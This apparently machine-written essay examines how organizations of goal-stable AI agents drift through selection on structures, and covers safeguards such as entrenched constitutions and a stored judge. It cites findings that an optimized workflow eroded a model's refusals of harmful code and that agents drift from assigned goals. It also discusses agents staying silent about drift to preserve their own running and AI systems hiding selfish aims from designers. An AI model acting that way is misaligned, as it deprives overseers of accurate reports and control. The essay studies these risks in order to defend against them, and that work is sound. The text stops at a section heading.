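# Institutional safeguards against organizational drift among agents with stable goals

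## What it means for agents to be stable and organizations to drift

Organizational drift is the slow departure of an organization from the purpose its founders gave it. Human organizations drift for many reasons, and an obvious one is that founders retire and their successors care about other things. Artificial agents could remove that reason. Software can copy itself exactly and correct its own errors, and several writers on advanced AI expect capable agents to work hard at keeping their goals as they are. But having members with stable goals doesn't guarantee that an organization will stay on course, so it may still need safeguards, which are institutional arrangements that prevent, detect or reverse drift.

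An imaginary foundation exists to rid a poor region of a parasitic disease. Its staff are all copies of one agent, started from the same saved state (a stored, tested copy of the agent), and the agent's only goal is to reduce the number of people sick with the disease. The foundation needs a way to compare its district offices, so it counts the patients each one treats per month. Offices with high counts get more copies and money, and new offices adopt their procedures. After ten reorganizations, the offices work mainly in towns, where patients are easy to reach. After thirty, a special unit is lobbying health ministries for a wider definition of the disease, which brings in many patients who were never very ill. After fifty, the foundation treats record numbers of people but has closed its last clinic in the villages where the parasite breeds.

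The founders would be appalled by what the organization has become, yet every copy of the agent still has the same goals as the first. The copy that books clinic rooms in town does it well, but its job doesn't include deciding where the clinics should be. Selection among ways of working also caused drift, because it favors whatever grows or gets copied fastest.

### The terms

A goal-stable agent keeps the same final goals through learning, copying and upgrades. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake. Its subgoals, which it pursues as means to other goals, may change often.

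This definition does not specify a mechanism, and some mechanisms are much weaker than others. In *Goals That Grow Back*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asks what would happen if somebody deleted the sentence that states an agent's goal. Most present systems would lose the goal. An agent that "possesses" its goal, in his sense, would rebuild it from memories and habits. Goertzel also argues that vetting every deliberate self-modification is not enough, because values also erode through forgetting and corruption, which such vetting does not cover.

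Structure means the roles, routines, measures, rules and decision procedures that make an organization act as it does, apart from its members' goals. The foundation's structure includes the patient count and the rule that new offices copy successful ones.

There is some evidence that structure can change what a group does even when its members stay the same. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents in assigned roles, using the same language model and the same twelve business tasks. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals but worse on the behavior specification that Anthropic trains the model to follow. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, scored the consultancy teams' proposals at 0.38 for ethics on a scale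 from 0 to 1, against 0.72 for the single agent. The transcripts give some idea why. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics. Other agents did object, but their colleagues did not answer and then left them off later emails.

The effect varies widely across models and tasks. With the later Opus 4.5, it nearly vanished in the consultancy tasks and in a hospital task but persisted in full in a news recommendation task. OpenAI's GPT models showed no consistent gap. The experiment compares two arrangements at one moment, so it demonstrates an effect of structure, not drift over time. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more ordinary case of the same kind, in which an agent assigned to verify answers rejects results that already satisfy the task because it puts its role ahead of the team's overall job.

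Organizational drift is a lasting change in what an organization in fact pursues, away from its founding purpose, that its founders would not have endorsed. What an organization in fact pursues is what its decisions systematically bring about, which can differ from its stated purpose. The foundation's charter still names the parasite, and every member of staff would cite it sincerely, so the evidence of drift lies in decisions where the purpose favors one choice and the patient count favors another. The word "lasting" excludes ordinary mistakes that somebody notices and corrects.

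### What does not count as drift

Most change in an organization is adaptation, the same goal pursued by new means. If a vaccine arrives and the foundation shuts its clinics to run vaccination campaigns, its purpose is the same even though everything visible has changed. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues similarly that a single agent intent on keeping its final goals will still routinely revise its subgoals as it learns.

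The trouble is that each step of a drift can look like adaptation from close up. There was a good argument for moving to the towns. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a long study of whether advanced AI could keep institutions stable for millions of years, proposes some signs that an AI's values have drifted as it learned, and they carry over fairly well to organizations:

- The new conduct plainly contradicts values that the original stated clearly.
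- A fair summary of the new conduct would convince the less-informed original that somebody had broken a rule it never wanted broken.
- The verdict depends on something that ought not to matter, such as the order in which the judge heard the arguments.

Digital founders have an advantage here, since a saved copy can still answer questions long afterwards. But the definition doesn't resolve a remaining difficulty. A founder just restored from storage may reject a sound change because it doesn't understand the reasons, and one briefed by the organization has heard only the organization's side.

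An organization also does not drift when its purpose is openly revised, as when the founders see the parasite beaten and decide to take on malaria. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution might do well to resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Whether a change counts as drift depends on whether the founders accepted the process that produced it, not on how large the change is.

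Competition can force an organization to change its conduct without changing its goal. Suppose a competitor for the same donors treats townspeople at half the price, and the foundation follows it into the towns to avoid closing. If the foundation would go back to the villages once the competitor vanished, its purpose is intact. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes an extreme version among emulations, which are software reproductions of particular human brains. Where emulations compete at the edge of subsistence, a modest gain in productivity lets one lineage outbid the rest. Competitors may then have to adopt alterations that raise output, even ones that risk insanity or changed values. Shulman expects such pressures to prevail unless there is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. Forced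 conduct can therefore end in changed goals. In an organization this may happen less visibly, and the organization has drifted if it keeps the routines it built to compete after the rival disappears.

Individual drift differs from organizational drift in that the agent's own goal changes. An organization can have both problems, but they need different repairs. Replacing an altered agent with a fresh copy from its saved state fixes individual drift. It doesn't fix organizational drift, because a fresh copy placed in the foundation's town office will keep booking rooms in town.

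### Why an agent would keep its goals

The argument that agents will want to keep their goals goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that almost all sufficiently capable systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. The transcript of his conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist's suggestion left it wanting to burn them, it would not only stop serving its old goal but work against it. The agent now considers that future terrible, so it guards against the change. More generally, an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, which gives it a reason to protect them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity.

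The core of the argument fits in one line. Let *u* be the agent's present utility function and *u′* one it might adopt instead. Write π(*u*) for the plan that is best by the standard of *u*, π(*u′*) for the plan that is best by *u′*, and V for the expected result of a plan as scored by *u*. Then

V(π(*u′*)) ≤ V(π(*u*)),

because π(*u*) is by definition the plan that scores highest under *u*. An agent that judges the switch by its present function cannot gain from it, and will usually lose.

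That last condition is essential. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) modeled agents whose every action also selects the utility function they will use next. They concluded that the power to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees what a modification will do and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that judges the future by whatever function it will hold by then has an incentive to adopt one that is easy to satisfy. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its interface and uses it to set its own utility permanently to the maximum. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already concluded, as Omohundro did, that an agent that evaluates correctly will not choose to modify its utility function.

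Everitt and colleagues' model also assumes that the modification itself affects neither the agent's utility nor the world around it. This may not hold for real agents, and most of the known exceptions arise when it doesn't. An agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or others might read its goals and refuse to deal with it until it values keeping promises for its own sake. Bostrom lists both exceptions, along with the case in which part of a utility function takes more storage than it is worth. The promise-keeping exception looks the most serious for organizations, since agents that can inspect one another may accept a small change of goals to secure a treaty.

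Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a philosophical objection to the whole argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent that drops its goal is never irrational about means, because it pursues the goal until the change and no longer has it afterwards. A critic in an online discussion of the paper answers with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the wish overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. If she doesn't press it, she fails to take a step that the blue wall requires while she still wants the wall blue.

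The reply seems right for any agent that cares now about how the wall ends up. It does not apply to an agent that discounts future failures because it will no longer mind them when they happen, and being rational does not prevent an agent from doing this. Goal preservation is therefore a property of agents built to judge the future by their present goals. Whether most advanced agents will be built this way is an empirical question.

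### Why digital agents could do it better than people

An agent that wants to keep its goal may still fail to do so. *AGI and Lock-in* lists hunger, aging, social pressure and new arguments among the things that shift human values. A digital agent can protect its goal better by storing many copies of it as discrete symbols and letting the majority overrule a damaged copy. If each copy of a bit independently goes wrong with a probability of 1 percent, the majority of three copies goes wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. Computation can also be protected from errors. A calculation of *w* steps takes on the order of *w* log *w* steps in an error-corrected form, which is practical even when *w* is huge. Keeping copies in distant places protects against a fire or earthquake that destroys a whole machine.

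Software also doesn't age, so no successor with other views has to take over. It is unclear how much not aging would reduce drift, even in human regimes. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but it also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer without aging.

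Error correction ensures that a machine stores data faithfully and runs its programs correctly, but it does not prevent changes that come from running a program correctly on new experience. An agent has to learn, and if its goals are spread through the same heuristics that learning alters, they may shift even when no data is corrupted. A goal also depends on concepts, such as what counts as "sick", and can change when they do. Error correction protects organizations even less, since the foundation could have gone through all fifty reorganizations without a single hardware error.

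### One shared goal, or many fixed ones

The foundation's copies have a shared goal, meaning one that gives every agent the same aim for the world. Goal stability doesn't guarantee this. If an agent's final goal is its own continued running, a thousand copies of it will have identically worded goals, but each goal will concern a different agent, and the copies will be rivals when hardware runs short. *AGI and Lock-in* raises this problem for emulations. People partly want their own happiness, so copies of one person could end up in conflict with each other.

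Shulman bases his paper on the same contrast. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. A member accepts deletion after a short task so that a fresh copy can replace it, whereas a self-concerned emulation would rather escape. In one of his examples, the victor in a war loses 90 percent of its population. Self-concerned individuals would see this as a 90 percent chance of death, while a superorganism would replace its losses and carry on. The distinction isn't fixed, though, because an agent that cares equally about two copies it is going to make has a reason to make them care about each other.

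Agents may also have fixed goals that differ from each other's, as when two lineages from different developers run an organization together. The organization's founding purpose is then a compromise, and the lineages may disagree about whether a later change is drift or an overdue correction.

Almost every argument about safeguards depends on which goal the agents hold. Suppose a copy in the town office has a perfectly stable goal and works out that the foundation has drifted from its purpose. If the copy shares the founders' goal, it has reason to report the drift, even if the report leads to the office's closure and its own deletion. If it wants above all to keep running, it has reason to stay quiet, because the drifted office pays for its hardware.

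### How stable present agents are

Goal stability is an assumption that language-model agents have not fully met in tests. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio under a standing instruction to pursue a goal, such as maximum profit. The models then received news items and stakeholder emails meant to push them toward an opposing goal, such as low emissions, but none of these messages ordered a change. The drift score measured how far the share of the budget invested in stocks that fit the original goal fell below the share in a run without this pressure, from 0 for no drift to 1 for complete drift. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the profit goal was plainly worded, and were much lower when the wording was more emphatic.

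In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profit as a temporary means before returning to cutting emissions. All drifted substantially except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which held its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). In its few lapses, it failed to sell stocks it should have sold. The most likely cause of the drift was pattern-matching, in which agents repeated the behavior in their own record, though the paper describes its evidence for this as only suggestive.

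Newer models do much better on the original pressure test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated it and found that every model except the old GPT-4o-mini held the profit goal over 30 steps with almost no drift. The newer models then took over a portfolio, including its record, from a GPT-4o-mini that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. Some others identified the right goal but still failed to return to it, and only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the trading experiments. Both studies tested goals set by a prompt, so they leave open how well goals acquired in training would hold. The takeover result is still troubling for organizations, whose members routinely take over each other's work, because the record of another agent's work pulled the successors off course even though their instructions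 contained the right goal.

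## How an organization can drift when its members do not

Suppose that developers cure the weakness in those takeover tests, so that every agent keeps its goal no matter whose records it inherits. The foundation could still abandon the villages. The argument for this comes from evolutionary theory, except that the things that evolve are structures, while the agents working inside them stay the same:

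1. Structures vary. The foundation's offices don't all work in the same way.
2. Organizations keep structures and copy them. A new office starts with the procedures of an older one.
3. Some structures spread faster than others.
4. The features that make a structure spread are not always the ones that make it serve the founding purpose.
5. The most common structure can therefore move away from the purpose, although no member's goal has changed.

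People disagree about whether a practice can spread between offices without serving the organization's purpose, and whether members who care about that purpose would let that happen. Hardly anyone would deny that offices differ or that they copy each other.

### The conditions for selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires genes. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses them to argue that competition will produce selfish AI systems. Its argument is about populations of AI agents, but the conditions apply just as well to organizational structures.

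One condition is variation, meaning that individuals differ in their traits. The foundation's offices all employ copies of the same agent, but they differ in what they count, when they open and who can overrule whom. A second condition is retention, meaning that later versions resemble earlier ones. Hendrycks points out that retention does not require reproduction. A structure persists if an office keeps its manual for another month or if another office imitates it. Digital organizations should retain structure unusually well, since they can duplicate a whole office, including its files and permissions. The third condition is differential fitness, meaning that variants propagate at different rates. Office structures meet it when offices with one structure survive longer, grow more or attract more imitators than offices with another.

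Hendrycks's appendix adds a more precise version from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which the trait must help cause the difference in spread. If offices copy the town manual only because its author works at headquarters, the manual spreads without having any advantage. That would still change the organization, but by an accident that could as easily have favored the villages. Selection is more worrying because it changes the organization in the same direction every round.

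Economists have long compared a firm's routines to genes, because routines store the firm's know-how. In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) adopts the comparison but adds that routines, unlike genes, operate under rules that somebody designed. Most objections to the selection argument start from that difference.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates selection from every other source of change in a population. The version in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, with capital letters for averages, is

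ΔZ = Cov(*wᵢ*/W, *zᵢ*) + E(*wᵢδᵢ*)/W.

Here *zᵢ* is the amount of some trait in unit *i*, and *wᵢ* is the unit's fitness, meaning the number of units in the next round that carry on its structure, itself included. *δᵢ* is the difference in the trait between a unit and its successors. Z and W are the averages of *zᵢ* and *wᵢ*, Cov is the covariance, and E is the mean over all units. The average trait changes because units with more of it leave more successors, or because the trait changes between a unit and its successors. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, explains that the first term expresses selection and the second covers everything else. He adds that applications that drop the second term attract much criticism.

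The equation shows how members can stay fixed while their organization changes. If the trait is how far a member's goal departs from the founders' goal, every member scores zero, so the covariance between fitness and the trait is zero. Copying leaves goals intact, so every *δᵢ* is zero too, and the average goal does not change. Suppose instead that the trait is the structure of an office, with *zᵢ* = 1 for an office that uses a town template and 0 for one that uses a village template. The covariance is then positive whenever town offices leave more successors than village offices, and members' goals do not appear in it.

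Suppose the two templates start out equally common and the town template spreads 5 percent faster per round, so *w* is 1.05 for town offices and 1 for village offices. The covariance, 0.25 × 0.05, divided by the average fitness of 1.025 is about 0.012, so the town share rises from 50 to 51.2 percent in the first round. After *n* rounds there are 1.05ⁿ town offices for every village office. The town share is 62 percent after 10 rounds, 77 percent after 25 and 92 percent after 50. If a village office devotes 90 percent of its work to the founding purpose and a town office 60 percent, the average across offices falls from 75 percent to about 62 percent over the 50 rounds.

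Hendrycks stresses that the number of generations, not their length, matters for evolution. A digital foundation that reorganized every hour would get through 50 rounds in about two days.

The equation is an identity, so it is true of any population and doesn't explain why one template spreads faster. Both the 5 percent advantage and its constancy are assumptions. If towns fill up with clinics, the advantage may shrink and the two templates may settle into a mixture.

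Zhong, Frey and Hilbert (2022) applied the equation to real rules in *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drives of the institutional evolution*. They followed roughly 14,000 communities in Minecraft, an online building game, for two years. Administrators govern these communities by installing plug-ins, small programs that put rules into effect, so the researchers could see which rules each community had. They measured fitness by growth in membership. Plug-ins that strengthen administrators' control and those that broadcast information to players showed positive selection, while plug-ins for trade and chat did not. The second term of the equation was negative for the control plug-ins, meaning their share tended to fall for reasons unrelated to growth.

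The study shows that rules vary, spread and correlate with community growth in ways that researchers can measure. It can't establish whether the rules caused the growth, since growing communities may need more administration. It also didn't measure whether the players enjoyed themselves, so a rule could count as a success while making the game worse.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that comes closer to the case of fixed members. The researchers had a program called AFlow rearrange the steps in which one language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote code. After 20 rounds of changes, they kept the workflow that scored best on a coding test. The model itself never changed, but the share of requests for harmful code that the system refused fell from 36.3 percent to 5.6 percent.

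In the winning workflow, which looked harmless, the model wrote three independent answers and a further step combined them into one. That step could favor the more detailed answer, and in one case it chose code that really communicated with an attacker's server over code that only printed a simulation. This was one search with one model, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens. But it includes every element of the argument, including a kind of conduct that the score did not measure.

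### Why the members let it happen

A member that shared the founders' goal and saw the whole outcome would object, so the argument needs a reason why members that share that goal go along with the drift.

The most common reason is probably measurement. To copy the office that does most against the parasite, people need a way to identify it, and the foundation relies on the patient count. Shao and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated customer-service agent that learned from its own records. Its conduct was stable for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and came to associate refunds with high ratings, after which its conduct collapsed. Only the record it consulted had changed, not the underlying model.

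Harré describes a scheduling algorithm at Amazon that gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart. The schedules complied with company policy and did well on efficiency measures, but absences and safety incidents increased, workers protested, and the company eventually abandoned the system. Harré treats this as selection working against a bad set of rules. That selection worked because the people who suffered were the company's own staff and could respond in ways that affected the company. The foundation has no such protection, because villagers who never reach a clinic aren't included in the patient count, and their absence doesn't affect the town offices.

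Members may also see only their own part of the work. An organization has to split its purpose into smaller tasks, and Hendrycks notes that the parts may not add up to the original. In 2010, for example, the US Department of Agriculture ran a campaign urging Americans to eat more cheese while the Food and Drug Administration was urging them to eat less saturated fat. In the template example, even an agent that searched its own office carefully for drift might find none, because no office has to change. The mix of offices changes only because new ones more often use the town template.

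Hendrycks goes further and argues that a goal shared by every agent need not become the goal of the system. He cites the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which communities separate although all their members want some diversity. The example doesn't quite support the claim, because Schelling's residents each care about their own surroundings and so don't share a goal. The same is true of the fishers in another of Hendrycks's examples, who empty a sea although none of them wants to.

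A shared goal removes conflicts of interest, but it leaves problems of coordination. Suppose a clinic and a supply depot can each serve either villages or towns. If both choose villages, they cure 10 people a day. If both choose towns, they cure 6, and if they choose differently, they cure 2. Both want to cure as many people as possible. Once both serve towns, though, either one that switches alone cuts the total from 6 to 2, so each is right to stay. They can reach the better arrangement only by switching together, so both must know about it and have some way to agree on it.

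Finally, groups can make decisions that none of their members would make. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe the employees of a company they own themselves, who must decide whether to give up a pay raise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is right only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss is bearable. Three of them judge as follows:

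| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the raise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the group votes on the three reasons and then draws the conclusion, it will make a sacrifice that every member opposes. If it votes on the conclusion instead, it will be on record as accepting all three reasons but rejecting the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, and they proved that it extends beyond majority voting. If a procedure allows members any rational set of views, gives every member equal weight and applies the same rule to every question, it cannot guarantee that the group's judgments on logically connected questions will be complete and consistent and include everything that follows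 from them.

The problem also arises when the questions come up months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes give it a reason to do so even if a majority opposes the cuts.

Members with the same goals can end up in this position. Three copies of one agent, posted to different districts, could disagree about the facts in exactly the pattern of the table, though they might resolve the dilemma by pooling their evidence until they agree. The dilemma can produce a decision that nobody endorses, but it doesn't push decisions in any consistent direction. A steady movement toward the towns requires something that repeatedly favors the same kind of decision, as the patient count does.

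### Choosing the faithful structure

The 5 percent advantage depends on the foundation's own agents, who decide which offices to copy. If they share the founders' goal, they can copy the village template and close the town offices. Within one organization, the members largely decide which structures are kept and copied.

Inspectors can stop this drift while missing most town offices if the offices' copying advantage is small. Suppose that after each round of copying, inspectors find a fraction *r* of the town offices and convert them back to the village template. These conversions count in the second term of the Price equation, as changes between an office and its successors. If town offices have a copying advantage of *s*, their share shrinks toward zero as long as *r* is at least *s*/(1 + *s*). For an advantage of 5 percent, inspectors need to catch only one town office in 21 per round.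 If they catch 2 percent, the town share settles at 58 percent instead of climbing toward 100. If town offices leave twice as many successors as village offices, inspectors have to catch half of the town offices every round.

But the inspectors need a test of faithfulness that doesn't depend on the patient count, or they will convert the wrong offices. If they had one from the start, the foundation could have used it to decide which offices to copy. The reply therefore depends on how well the members can judge offices by their purpose, which is easier for some purposes than for others. A low required rate of repair helps because an occasional careful audit may still be practical when a careful evaluation of every office is not.

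Inspections also cost something. Harré models a population of firms in which a set of rules with share *q* spreads according to

d*q*/d*t* = *q*(V − V̄),

where V is what the rules achieve for the firm minus the cost of running them, and V̄ is the average of V across all rule sets. The costs include monitoring, enforcement, coordination and keeping the rules up to date. An inspection that protects the purpose but does nothing for growth lowers V. The foundation's members can decide which of their own offices to copy, but they can't decide how fast a rival foundation without inspectors will grow.

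The reply therefore works for a single organization whose members share a goal, can tell whether an office is serving it, and face no serious rival. It is weaker for agents whose fixed goal is their own survival.

### Selection by designers

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that much follows. The conditions are minimal, and Godfrey-Smith treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the clearest biological cases, variation is undirected, changes are small and individuals inherit from a few parents. Designers, by contrast, can foresee some effects of a change, replace a whole design at once and borrow from any source.

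Their main comparison is with domestication. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring, so they satisfy Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have made many of them meek and obedient. Which traits evolve depends on who or what does the selecting. Even fierce competition can select for good traits, as it did in aviation, where passengers and regulators cared about safety and flying became much safer.

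Hendrycks anticipated part of this. His appendix argues that people who choose between AI systems under competitive pressure will mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, so artificial selection has much the same effect as natural selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that the distinction between the two is crucial for predicting which traits will evolve, but they agree with him that AI systems would be dangerous if they reproduced and competed without human supervision.

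Boudry and Friederich argue more convincingly than Hendrycks on whether market competition will by default produce selfish, power-seeking AI. We can't infer which traits will win just because three minimal conditions are met. But organizational drift requires much less than Hendrycks's conclusion does. The selectors only have to use a criterion that differs from the foundation's purpose. Nobody in the foundation has to become selfish, and the selection doesn't have to be blind.

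Domestication offers limited protection against that. Breeders get the traits they select for, along with others they didn't think to check. Boudry and Friederich mention that domesticated potatoes often turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene, and warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". In the workflow search by Shao and colleagues, researchers chose the test and controlled which workflow survived, so the whole process was domestication. Most of the refusals disappeared anyway, because the test didn't measure them.

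Foresight helps once somebody knows what to look for. A breeder who has seen one poisonous potato can test the next crop, and agents with a shared goal have good reason to look for side effects and change the criterion when they find one. In discussing AI systems that might hide selfish aims from their designers, Boudry and Friederich point out that a gradual build-up of such aims would have to escape an effective response at every stage, over many generations. Slow organizational drift would also have to escape correction at every stage, and whether it does depends on how quickly the members check their work compared with how quickly they copy it.

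The selection argument shows that an organization can drift without any change in its members, but not that it must. It also shows where a safeguard could intervene. The table includes detection and repair, which are not among Lewontin's conditions, because they can cancel the effect of selection by acting through the second term of the Price equation.

| Safeguard | What it attacks | How it works |
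|---|---|---|
| Entrenched constitution | Variation | Forbids some structures before any office can try them |
| Mutual monitoring, testing and resets | Lack of detection and repair | Finds offices that have changed and restores a tested version |
| Limits on copying successful structures | Copying | Slows the spread of a structure until somebody has checked what it does |
| Refusal to deal with deviants | Differential success | Takes away the growth that a less faithful structure would bring |
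| Central coordination, up to a singleton | Differential success between organizations | Ends competition among them, unless it starts again between rival powers |

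## Entrenched constitutions

The foundation moved into the towns through ordinary reorganizations that its own staff could approve. Its founders could have made such changes harder. For a collective of agents, a constitution is the set of rules that determines how the collective may change its other rules and its structure. Entrenchment makes some rules harder to change than ordinary ones, or impossible. If an entrenched rule forbids a structure and the offices obey it, no office tries that structure, so selection cannot spread it.

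### Degrees of entrenchment

The mildest form of entrenchment is delay. Norwegian lawmakers must propose a constitutional change shortly after one general election and can vote on it only after the next, the news site The Local reports. This gives voters a chance to replace the people who want the change. Delay may be a much weaker safeguard among digital agents, because a copy of the foundation's agent that looks at the same patient counts a year later will probably vote the same way. If the foundation reorganizes every hour, everything around the frozen rule can also change 8,760 times during that year.

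Supermajority rules protect against mistakes that voters make independently. Suppose nine agents vote on a harmful change, and each has a 30 percent chance of mistaking it for a good one. If their mistakes are independent, the change passes about 10 percent of the time under a simple majority rule and about 2.5 percent of the time under a rule requiring six votes. If the nine are identical copies with identical briefings, they all make the same mistake, and the change passes 30 percent of the time under either rule.

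A second problem is that copying changes the electorate. Suppose each office has one vote and judges proposals by its own records, so town offices favor rules that suit them. With the 5 percent copying advantage from the earlier example, their share of the votes grows from half to two-thirds in 15 rounds. A higher threshold only delays the point at which they can pass rules alone. Vallier (2025), in *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, argues more generally that no voting rule with a few basic democratic properties can resist agents that create copies of themselves to vote. He suggests restricting who may create voters, or weighting votes by what the voters cost to run. The foundation could also give its votes to a fixed panel instead of to its offices.

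A stricter rule requires the consent of somebody outside the organization. For example, a charity that owns a company may have to approve changes to the company's purpose. An outsider's voting power doesn't increase as the town offices grow. But the outsider may depend on the organization for information or money, and can also drift.

The strictest form is the unamendable clause. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 lets two-thirds of both legislative chambers change most of its text, but Article 79 rules out any amendment that affects the principle of human dignity, democracy or the division of the country into states, among other things. Drift is still possible, because somebody has to decide whether an amendment affects those principles. In 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld an amendment that allowed secret wiretapping without review by a court. Three judges dissented because they thought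 the amendment violated the unamendable principles.

### What to entrench

Entrenching the purpose, the obvious choice, would not have saved the foundation. Its charter always named the parasite, and nobody proposed to change that, so a rule against changing the purpose would never have applied. An organization with an entrenched purpose can still change its methods and its interpretation of the purpose's wording.

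The founders could instead entrench a decision procedure, such as requiring a panel to approve every new office template. The collective can then adapt, and changes made through the procedure have the founders' endorsement. But a panel that sees only patient counts will approve the town template.

A third option is to entrench limits on reorganization. A rule that four-fifths of clinics must be within an hour's walk of a breeding site would have stopped the move to the towns. It would also have blocked the switch from clinics to vaccination campaigns, which the founders would have welcomed. And an office could still comply by keeping a village clinic that opens only one morning a week. Specific limits like this work only against drift that the founders foresee. Broadly worded purposes cover more cases, but someone has to interpret them.

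### Interpretation and the stored judge

The main weakness of entrenched rules is that people can reinterpret their fixed wording. When the foundation's lobbying unit widened the definition of the disease, it changed what the charter required without amending it.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose to store the goal as a mind instead of a text. We can't ask the authors of the Bible what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies create, and they didn't write down enough for us to work it out. A stored mind could answer such questions. Their procedure has roughly five steps:

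1. The founders train a judge, which may be an AI system or an emulated person. An AI judge spends a long time discussing edge cases with the founders, so that it learns what the goal is for as well as how they phrased it. Then they save it.
2. When a hard case comes up, the institution starts the judge afresh from its saved state. The judge has had no career in the organization that could have changed its views, and it learns only what it needs for the case.
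3. For important decisions, the institution starts many copies and briefs them differently, with the evidence and arguments in different orders. The copies compare their conclusions, and they can also advise on how to brief further copies.
4. Less-informed copies check better-informed ones. They question the reasoning, and other systems search for accurate summaries of it that would lead a less-informed copy to reject it.
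5. If the disagreement persists, the institution chooses an option that may not be the best but is definitely not a catastrophe.

Suppose a new blood test detects people who carry the parasite but feel well, and one unit of the foundation proposes to count these carriers as sick. For the same money, the foundation can treat 900 carriers in the towns or cure 400 sick people in the villages. If a third of the carriers would otherwise fall ill, the town program prevents 300 illnesses and the village program is better. If half would, it prevents 450 and the town program is better. But if carriers count as sick, the town program scores higher, 900 to 400, no matter how many of them would have fallen ill.

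The foundation starts six fresh copies of its stored judge. Three first read a hospital study estimating that half of carriers fall ill, and they support the proposal. The other three first read a village survey estimating that a third do, and they oppose it. The order of reading shouldn't matter, so the split is a warning. When the copies compare notes, they soon agree that a healthy carrier isn't sick and that treating carriers is worthwhile only for the illnesses it prevents, but they can't agree on how many illnesses that is.

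One copy studies the question further and still argues for moving to the towns, based on a complicated forecast of how the infection will spread. A less-informed copy is then told, accurately, that the foundation would be relying on an untested forecast to close clinics where people are ill now. This copy objects, so the panel falls back on the safe option. The village clinics stay open, offices may treat carriers who come to them but may not add them to the patient count, and the foundation pays for a better study. If the share turns out to be a half, some people will have fallen ill because of the delay. But the foundation can then shift money to the towns, which would count as adaptation rather than drift.

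The procedure addresses part of the earlier worry about restored founders, who either know too little or have heard only the organization's side. Varying the briefings reveals when a verdict depends on the briefing, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that every copy makes or facts that the organization has left out of every briefing.

A more basic problem is that somebody has to refer the case to the founders. The proposal to count carriers was easy to spot because it explicitly changed the meaning of a word. The original move to the towns happened through dozens of small decisions, none of which looked like a question for the founders. To catch such changes, the constitution would need an automatic trigger, such as a review whenever the share of clinics in villages has fallen by a tenth since the last review. The founders would still have to guess which quantities to watch.

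### One interpreter or many

An institution can let each agent interpret the goal for itself, or it can have every agent follow one central source of interpretation. *AGI and Lock-in* tentatively favors the central source when the goal is complex. The institution can then put a lot of effort into getting each interpretation right. Supervisors can check whether an agent knows what the central judges would decide and, separately, whether it is motivated to follow them. Both checks are simpler than checking whether the agent's own values match the complicated original goal. An agent that wants to follow the judges will also ask them about unfamiliar cases, whereas an agent that relies on its own version of the goal might not.

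The selection argument gives another reason to centralize interpretation. If a hundred offices each decide what "sick" means, their definitions will vary a little. Offices with broad definitions will report more patients, and the foundation will copy them more often. The definition will then widen even if no office changes its own. Central interpretation prevents this by giving every office the same definition.

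A mistake by a central interpreter, however, affects every office at once, and the interpreter is an obvious target for anyone who wants to corrupt the institution. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests having several interpreters who settle their disagreements before anyone acts on the result. Offices in different star systems could wait years for an answer, so they would have to do more of the interpreting themselves. Central interpretation looks clearly better for the foundation, because its offices can reach headquarters in seconds.

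### Binding more capable successors

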